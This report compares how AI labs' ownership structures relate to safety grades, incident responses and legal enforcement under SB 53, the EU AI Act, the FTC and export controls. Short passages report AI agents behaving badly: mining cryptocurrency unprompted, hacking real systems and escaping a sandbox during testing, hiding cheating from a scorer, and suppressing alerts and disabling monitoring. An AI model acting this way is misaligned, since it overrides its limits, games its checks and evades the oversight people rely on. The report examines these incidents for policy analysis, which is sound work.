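The institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026, using company documents, research papers, news reports, benchmark results and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in the domains they knew best, and each decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades in each of six domains, then averaged the six domain scores to get an overall score from 0 (F) to 4 (A).

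| Lab | Who controlled it in June 2026 | Overall | Governance | Other five domains (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Trust with the right to elect most directors | C+ (2.66) | B | 2.5 |
| OpenAI | Charity | C (2.28) | C | 2.1 |
| Google DeepMind | Listed parent, whose two founders have about half the votes | C (2.01) | C- | 2.0 |
| Meta | One founder | D+ (1.32) | D+ | 1.0 |
| Zhipu | Founders and their allies; listed in Hong Kong | D- (0.88) | F | 0.7 |
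| Alibaba | Listed parent, led by senior managers | D- (0.87) | D- | 0.7 |
| xAI | One founder, through SpaceX | F (0.65) | F | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek | One founder | F (0.47) | F | 0.3 |
| Mistral | Private company in France | F (0.33) | F | 0.1 |

The last column converts the published letter grades back into numbers, so it is only approximate.

Anthropic led five of the six domains. OpenAI led the sixth, risk assessment, because it tested for a wider range of dangers and used more outside testers. But in existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human ability, Anthropic led with a D+, the same letter as OpenAI's grade.

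Anthropic and OpenAI, the two labs with special structures, scored highest, but the gap between them (0.38) is wider than the gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind (0.27). Control by one founder predicts very little about a lab's score. Meta and xAI are both controlled by one founder, and the gap between their scores (0.67) is slightly wider than the gap between Anthropic and Google DeepMind (0.65).

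Several news outlets reported in July that AI companies had weakened their safety commitments. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) cites the index as its source. NPR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) mentions only a "new third-party review", but its date and main finding match, so it almost certainly describes the index too. These reports are not separate evidence from the index.

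The reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause when their models approached certain levels of danger. Such promises could be the most burdensome a lab makes. Anthropic has a trust, OpenAI a charity, Google DeepMind an ordinary listed parent and Meta a controlling founder, so the finding weakens the case that structure matters a great deal.

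### Other ratings, and the pledges to governments

SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates the labs' written safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) applies SaferAI's method to twelve companies. Its 65 weighted criteria are adapted from risk management in other dangerous industries and cover how a company identifies, analyses, reduces and governs risk. A company gets 0% on a criterion if its framework doesn't mention the principle and 100% if its measures are exemplary, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025).

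In July 2025 SaferAI scored Anthropic at 35%, OpenAI at 33%, Meta at 22%, Google DeepMind at 20% and xAI at 18%. It rated none of them better than "weak". Google DeepMind scored poorly despite its good safety research because its framework contained few firm commitments.

In SaferAI's ratings, the two labs with special structures have a clear lead, but a written commitment may not last. Anthropic earned its 35% with a framework that still contained the promise to pause, and the company dropped that promise seven months later. The ratings also aren't fully independent of the Future of Life Institute's index, which used SaferAI's criteria and some of its evidence in one of six domains, although the institute's own reviewers did the grading.

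In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on how well they had kept their voluntary commitments to the White House. They divided the eight commitments into specific actions and gave companies credit for each action they had publicly shown they were taking. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 52%. The average for protecting a model's parameters from theft was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of those companies may have had good security but not disclosed it, since describing defences publicly can help thieves.

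The promise to publish a safety framework is the easiest part of the Seoul pledge to check. Of the 20 companies that had signed by early 2025, 12 had published a framework by the time SaferAI assessed them. Of the nine labs in the index, five signed and have published a framework, Zhipu and Mistral signed but have not published one, and DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed. Meta and xAI are among the five, so a lab doesn't need a trust or a charity to keep this part of the pledge, though xAI finished its framework six months late.

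The more important part of the pledge is to hold back a model that is too dangerous. Nobody has a good record of whether companies do this, because each company judges its own models against a limit it set itself.

### Why the ranking is weak evidence about structure

Anthropic and OpenAI, the two labs with special structures, take the top two of nine places, which would happen once in 36 times if the ranks were random. But structure may not explain the result, because most of the other seven labs differ from these two in many other ways, including their country, their size and whether they publish their models' weights. Among the five labs with American owners, the same result would happen by chance once in ten times. Anthropic and OpenAI also aren't really separate cases, because Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI.

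Part of the link is also built into the grades, because one of the 37 indicators is a company's legal structure. A lab can get credit for having a trust or a charity whether or not it changes any decisions. That indicator belongs to the governance domain, alongside three on the treatment of whistleblowers. Leaving out the whole domain doesn't change the order much, as the table shows. Zhipu and Alibaba tie, and Anthropic's lead over Google DeepMind shrinks from about 0.6 points to about 0.5. Reviewers also considered governance when they graded safety frameworks, where they criticised Meta for giving its board no power over releases. Still, counting governance in the grades seems to explain only a small part of the ranking.

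Disclosure probably explains much more. The five companies that answered the institute's survey ranked above the four that didn't. xAI answered for the previous edition but not for this one, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. Answering the survey is itself an indicator, and it helps a company's score on others. When the institute's staff rated whistleblower policies, for example, they gave zero points wherever they had no information.

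Google, an ordinary company, did about as well in that rating as two labs with special structures. It scored 5.6 out of 10 for its whistleblower policy, compared with 5.7 for Anthropic and 5.4 for OpenAI. Google doesn't publish such a policy, so much of its score depends on what it told the institute in the survey.

The institute acknowledges that it can't always tell a secretive company from a careless one, and that it has to assume official reports are true. All three leading labs got their best grades for sharing information and their worst for existential safety. In the domain that depends most on how models behave and what harm they have done, Zhipu and Alibaba both got a C- and Meta got a D-, although Meta scored well above them overall.

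Chinese labs also have less reason to make the voluntary promises that reviewers look for, because national rules already require some of the same things. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) noted that these rules hold Chinese companies to a higher minimum standard than Western ones on some indicators. China requires companies to label AI-generated text, for instance, while the 2026 edition found no text watermarking at Anthropic or OpenAI. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises labs that publish their weights, since their customers can add the safety controls they need. That is a fair point about ordinary business use, but it doesn't address customers who want to remove the controls.

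The reviewers have strong views. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the seven, said in a comment published by the Future of Life Institute that companies now plan to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His claim goes further than the companies' frameworks do. Anthropic's, for example, still requires the company to argue that a model's benefits justify its risks. Severe reviewers probably lowered every company's grade, but it is less clear that they changed the ranking.

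The hardest problem is that founders who worry about AI choose both an unusual structure and a cautious policy. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, when its trust was due to elect only one of five directors. The founders evidently wanted such a policy already and would probably have written one without the trust. The structure could still matter if those founders leave or change their minds, but a ranking from 2026 can't test that.

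### What happened when a lab's structure changed

Following one company over time removes some of these problems, because its history and most of its staff stay the same. OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, and its grade fell from C+ in that winter's index to C the next summer. But its summer score of 2.28 was only 0.02 short of a C+, so the real decline may have been tiny.

Grades also changed at labs where control stayed the same. Meta rose from D to D+ under Mark Zuckerberg, partly because of its new safety framework. DeepSeek fell from D to F under Liang Wenfeng. xAI fell from D to F after SpaceX bought it, but Elon Musk controlled it before and after the sale. Between the two editions, the institute also added a reviewer and two indicators, on safety incidents and military work, so some of the grade changes may be due to the change in method.

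Published safety research gives a second before-and-after comparison. The institute's count covers work relevant to extreme risks and builds on a list by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman. The last column is extrapolated from each lab's pace in the first five months of 2026.

| Lab | 2024 | 2025 | January–May 2026 | 2026 at the same pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 11 | 20 | 8 | 19 |
| OpenAI | 12 | 9 | 5 | 12 |
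| Google DeepMind | 11 | 9 | 7 | 17 |
| Meta | 5 | 1 | 3 | 7 |

OpenAI doesn't seem to have published less safety research after the reorganisation. Its output grew by about a third, while Google DeepMind's nearly doubled with no change of ownership. The numbers are small, and Stein-Perlman's list stops in July 2025, after which the institute's staff chose what to include. The counts therefore don't suggest that the reorganisation reduced OpenAI's output, but they can't rule out a modest effect.

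xAI gave up its legal duty to consider society in May 2024. Twelve days after the change took effect at the latest, it signed the Seoul pledge, its first formal promise on severe risks. Losing a special structure clearly didn't stop Musk from making safety promises.

### Comparing incidents

Incidents show how a lab behaves when something goes wrong, but counting them can mislead. If a careful lab has four serious incidents in a year and reports three, while a careless lab has ten and reports one, the careful lab will look three times as dangerous. ChatGPT also has far more users than Claude, so more tragedies would involve ChatGPT even if the two were equally safe.

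It is more useful to compare how labs responded. These cases come from the evidence that the Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers.

| Lab | What happened | What the lab did |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Hackers it linked to the Chinese state used Claude against about 30 organisations in 2025 | Banned the accounts, alerted victims and authorities, and published a report |
| OpenAI | Staff reportedly wanted to warn Canadian police about a user who later killed eight people | Banned the account but didn't tell the police; loosened its rules on contacting them after the attack |
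| Google | A father alleged in a lawsuit that Gemini drove his adult son to suicide | Said that Gemini had referred the son to a crisis line many times |
| Alibaba | An agent in training began mining cryptocurrency on the company's chips without instructions | Caught it with a firewall, and described it in a research paper |
| DeepSeek | A security firm found a database of more than a million records open to anyone | Closed it within about 30 minutes, but never replied to the firm |

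DeepSeek, which got an F overall, fixed its problem fastest, probably because closing a database has almost no downside. OpenAI faced a harder choice, since reporting users to the police intrudes on their privacy and most alarming conversations don't lead to violence, but it still changed its rules only after people had died. Meta, led by its founder, also acted late on its chatbots for teenagers. Both companies were under heavy public criticism by the time they acted.

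Anthropic's response looks the best of the five, but its case was also the easiest in one respect, because outsiders were misusing its product and disclosure made the company look vigilant. Some security experts complained that its report left out technical details they needed to check its claims. Disclosure is more impressive when the lab itself is at fault, as when OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta revealed in the summer of 2026 that their models had hacked real systems during testing. OpenAI's charity, Anthropic's trust and Meta's controlling founder had all failed to prevent the same kind of accident. A lab that has reported no similar accidents may be safer, or it may not have looked for them.

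### The Pentagon's demand

Several labs faced a similar choice in February 2026, which makes for a better comparison than most. The US Defense Department wanted contracts that would let it use AI models for any lawful purpose.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract, worth up to $200 million, and sued after the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk", a label the Pentagon had never before given an American company.

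OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon two days after Amodei's refusal. After a public backlash, it added wording against intentional surveillance of Americans. It says its technical controls and existing law also keep its models out of autonomous weapons. Google agreed that spring to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks. It said it opposed the same two uses but did not publicly demand guarantees.

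On this question, charity-controlled OpenAI behaved more like Google than like Anthropic. The public, rather than the charity, seems to have prompted OpenAI's changes. Anthropic's refusal is strong evidence that its leaders would accept a loss to keep a commitment, because the loss was real and outsiders could see it. The refusal doesn't show that the company's military work was harmless. Washington Post reporting suggested that Claude may have played a part in targeting a school in Minab, Iran, where a strike killed at least 175 people, most of them young girls. Anthropic neither confirmed nor denied this, and Amodei said he did not know how the military had used the model.

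The trust doesn't easily explain why Anthropic refused the Pentagon either, because Anthropic gave up its promise to pause in the same month, under the same leaders and trust. A better explanation is that Anthropic probably had less to lose by refusing the Pentagon than by keeping the promise to pause. The refusal put one large customer at risk, while a long pause could have lost Anthropic its place among the leading labs.

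## Who can enforce a lab's safety promises?

Shareholders, state and federal officials, foreign regulators and employees can all hold a lab to account in some way. Most can act against a lab that misleads people, but few can make it hold back a dangerous model. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large labs to follow their own published safety frameworks, but a lab may rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, almost two months after the law took effect, and published both.

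### Shareholders

Only shareholders can sue the directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC), such as OpenAI Group or Anthropic, for failing to balance profit against the public's interests. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires shareholders who sue to together own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if the company is listed, 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

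At OpenAI's reported valuation of $1.25 trillion, the 2% stake needed to sue is worth about $25 billion, so only its largest investors could sue alone. At Anthropic's listing price of $83, about 24,100 shares, worth $2 million, would be enough. A group of safety campaigners could afford that, though they would normally need to have owned shares when the directors made the decision they were challenging. If OpenAI goes public, its threshold will also fall to $2 million.

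Members of the public can't sue a lab's directors for neglecting humanity's interests. Directors owe no duty to people merely because those people would benefit from the company's mission or suffer from its conduct. Someone injured by a model can still sue over the injury under ordinary law.

Even shareholders who qualify will find it hard to win. The law treats directors as having done their duty if they were informed, had no conflict of interest, and did not choose something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares in the company isn't by itself a conflict.

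Delaware's Court of Chancery applied this protection in July 2026, in a case about MPower Financing, a student-loan company and PBC. MPower was short of cash, and a committee of independent directors accepted a rescue from two lenders that let them raise their combined stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other shareholders argued that the directors should have sought a better price. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) explains that directors of an ordinary company must get the best available price when they sell control, but that the court held PBC directors don't have to. The court dismissed the case, partly because the shareholders had accepted that the directors were independent.

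Under the ruling, shareholders would struggle to win damages if Anthropic's directors turned down a high bid because the buyer was careless about safety. But the law equally protects directors who consider a model's dangers and release it anyway. Shareholders would have a better chance of winning a lawsuit against a board that approved a release without seeing the test results, because those directors might not count as informed.

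Shareholders in any Delaware company, PBC or not, can also sue directors who made no real effort to monitor a central risk. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let a suit go ahead against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products had caused a fatal listeria outbreak. The shareholders had plausibly alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. A lab's board could face a similar claim if it never heard about dangerous test results, but it would probably not be liable if it had a reasonable monitoring system and still made a bad decision.

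### Attorneys general

State officials have a power over OpenAI that they don't have over its main rivals, because a charity controls it. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charities that hold assets in the state, even those registered elsewhere. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI lets him question the company's senior managers at least every quarter. He can also hire experts, at the OpenAI Foundation's expense, to review a proposed change of control or mission. He agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring on the condition that the information it gave him was accurate, so he could revisit that decision if any of it was seriously false.

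California Attorney General Bonta relied on broader laws when he sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. The cover of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws and names the Foundation as a defendant alongside the company. The cover doesn't cite SB 53, but the complaint could still allege breaches of it, because the unfair competition law lets the state sue over breaches of other laws.

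California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, failed to follow its own internal policies, and misled the public about both. He also alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. His office had served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September (*Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). According to Bonta, the company answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

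No court has tested these claims yet. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) includes a response from OpenAI's spokesperson, who said the suit appears to single the company out for a problem every major lab has identified. He also said OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

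Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Bonta is also seeking damages. The maximum penalty under the unfair competition law is $2,500 per violation, but courts can count each misled customer as a separate violation. The maximum for a million misled customers would be $2.5 billion.

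The nuisance claim could matter more for safety. If Bonta wins, a judge could set conditions on OpenAI's internal tests, which the published powers of its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) don't clearly cover. But a trial could take years, and OpenAI will probably train several more generations of models in that time.

Other states have acted too, mostly under consumer protection law:

- **Florida** sued OpenAI in June 2026 over harm to ChatGPT's users. It also sued Sam Altman personally, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*. If that succeeds, a chief executive could be liable whatever kind of board he answers to.
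- **Iowa** led a group of 15 attorneys general who told OpenAI in August to preserve everything related to the Hugging Face attack, as MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports.
- **Alabama** issued a subpoena later that month. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that it is investigating whether OpenAI broke the state's consumer protection laws.

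These laws apply to any company, whether or not it has a charity for Bonta to supervise. In January 2026 his office sent xAI a letter demanding that it stop producing sexualised images of people without their consent, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). Bonta could make that demand even though Elon Musk controls xAI.

### Safety laws in California, New York and Europe

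SB 53 was the first American law written specifically for frontier labs. Its main duties fall on developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 20 trillion fragments of text would just exceed the computing limit. The revenue test includes the revenue of affiliated companies, so a lab can't avoid the law by being a small unit of a large group.

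*California Senate Bill 53* (State of California, 2025) requires these developers' safety frameworks to cover ten subjects, including how they manage catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. The developers must also publish a risk summary with each new model and send the state a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, and Illinois has since enacted one, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In Europe, the AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model there. Companies can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary code of practice.

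| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Duties began in August 2025, and fines became possible in August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher |
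| Who enforces it | California's attorney general | New York's attorney general, with a new office in the state's financial regulator | European Commission |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta still has to obey the AI Act, but must show its compliance another way.

The European Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a company to restrict or withdraw the model. It could fine Alphabet up to about $12 billion, roughly 12,000 times the most California could fine it for one violation. But the Commission has had these powers only since August 2026. When Grok was producing sexualised images in January 2026, the Commission instead opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, which covers large online platforms such as X.

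### How SB 53 makes a promise binding

Before 2026, a lab that broke its own safety framework mainly risked damage to its reputation. Under SB 53, California's attorney general can sue a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". A developer can also be penalized for a seriously misleading statement about its compliance, unless it made the statement in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

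The maximum penalty of $1 million is small for a large lab. Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million as they softened the bill, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. A public finding that a lab had broken its promises could hurt it far more than the fine, by driving away customers and staff.

A larger problem is that the lab decides what to promise. Suppose one lab promises four weeks of outside testing for every model but gives a new model only two. A second lab promises "appropriate" testing and gives its model one week. The first lab has broken the law and the second probably hasn't, even though the first tested for twice as long. A lawyer at either lab would have good reason to prefer the vaguer wording. OpenAI wrote a narrower framework for SB 53 than the one it already had, which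 suggests this concern is realistic.

The first public accusation of a breach led to a dispute over this kind of wording. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards against misalignment that OpenAI's framework required for a model with such strong hacking abilities. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it had complied. It said the wording was ambiguous, and that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work by itself for long periods. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have cleared up the ambiguity before the release. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, said SB 53 sets a very low floor: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice".

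The group made a second accusation in September, after OpenAI released Astra. According to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the group said OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but had not done so. This accusation is easier for outsiders to check because they can look for the documents. SB 53 is useful when labs make specific promises, but it also gives them a reason to avoid making them.

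California could reduce labs' incentive to be vague by requiring more detail. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) treats how much detail to require as one of the main choices the state still has to make. If officials rejected frameworks that did not properly explain a lab's thresholds or safeguards, vagueness would become a legal risk too.

### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face attack?

California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Most kinds of incident count under the law only if they cause death, injury or a catastrophe, and the attack caused none of these. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

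But a lab must also report when a model deceives it to get around the lab's controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law excludes only tests designed to bring out this deception, though KQED describes the exclusion as covering the kind of test OpenAI was running. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, and many of the agents were trying to hide their cheating from the automated scorer. A prosecutor could therefore argue that OpenAI had to report the incident, though OpenAI could answer that fooling a scorer is different from escaping the company's control.

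A later case fits the rule better. According to Boone, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If OpenAI reported this to the state, the public wouldn't necessarily know, because SB 53 keeps such reports confidential. From January 2027, California must publish a yearly summary of these reports without company names.

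OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026, a month after the attack, it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

### Securities law and the Federal Trade Commission

Companies that sell shares must not mislead investors about important facts. If Anthropic told investors that its monitoring was reliable while hiding evidence that it wasn't, shareholders could sue for their losses once the truth came out and its share price fell. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, could also act. In 2024 it fined two investment firms, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for false claims about how they used AI.

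Neither of those cases involved a safety promise. Investors would also find it hard to claim that Anthropic hid the risk of a catastrophe, or of decisions that could hurt them, because its prospectus warns of both.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices, whoever owns the company. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation begun that summer. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the FTC wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change its models' design, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding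 Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception. It obtains an order telling the company how to behave, and can then seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook, now Meta, agreed to an order on privacy in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. It also had to set up an independent privacy committee on its board, which reduced Mark Zuckerberg's personal control over privacy decisions. A regulator can impose some of the oversight that a controlling founder has chosen not to create, though in this case it did so seven years after the first order.

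### The national government

In June 2026 the US government stopped a lab from offering its best models, which no charity, trust or shareholder is publicly known to have done. An executive order that month called for a voluntary arrangement to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and explicitly did not require a licence. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July.

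OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government now has a licensing system in practice. The government has used this power over both a lab with a trust and one with a controlling charity. Neither structure could have protected its lab from an export order, and the government didn't need either structure in order to act.

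This power works much faster than a lawsuit, but the government doesn't have to use it to enforce safety promises. Officials could block a careful lab for political reasons, or approve a careless one. In November 2026 the administration refused to release information about its testing arrangement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), so outsiders can't tell whether the government applies the same standard to every lab.

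### Employees

Every outside enforcer needs to know what happened inside the lab, and employees often know first. Until May 2024, OpenAI had exit agreements under which departing staff could lose their shares if they criticised the company. SB 53 now bars labs from punishing certain employees for reporting a serious danger or a breach of the law, or using a contract to stop them from doing so.

The protection covers staff whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. They can go to California's attorney general, a federal authority, their own manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. A large lab must also let them report anonymously within the company and must normally share those reports with its directors every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the lab has to provide clear and convincing evidence that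 it would have dismissed the person anyway.

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

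The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator. He said that talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. A lab has legitimate reasons to protect secrets, especially ones that could help attackers or competitors. But METR's job is to find problems that a lab has missed or played down, and it can't do that well if staff are afraid to speak to it frankly.

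SB 53 may not protect the researchers even if their account is accurate, because it doesn't cover disclosures to METR. Dario Amodei's plan for a joint slowdown relies heavily on evaluators like METR, but state law gives employees more protection when they complain to a manager than when they talk to such an evaluator. The law also excludes contractors, whom lawmakers removed from the bill before it passed.

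### Do common legal duties make ownership matter less?

Most of the people who can take action against a lab can do so whoever owns it.

| Who can act | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney general, under charity law | Yes | No | No |
| Shareholders, to enforce a PBC's balancing duty | With 2% of the shares | With $2 million of shares | No such duty |
| Attorney general, under SB 53 or consumer law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
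| Investors whom the company misled | Yes | Yes | Yes, through the parent company |
| FTC, Commerce Department and European Commission | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Duties that apply to all labs make ownership matter less for disclosure and honesty. In 2025, Musk's xAI could release Grok 4 without a safety report and face no penalty, but since January 2026, xAI and Anthropic have both had to publish one for each new frontier model. Export controls can also override any owner's decision to release a model.

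Ownership still strongly affects how cautious a lab chooses to be. SB 53 holds labs to the promises they make but doesn't require those promises to be strict, so a lab with cautious owners may take on more legal risk than a lab whose owner promises very little. Congress could narrow that difference. The three main federal bills would all let the government block dangerous models, but none had become law by 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).
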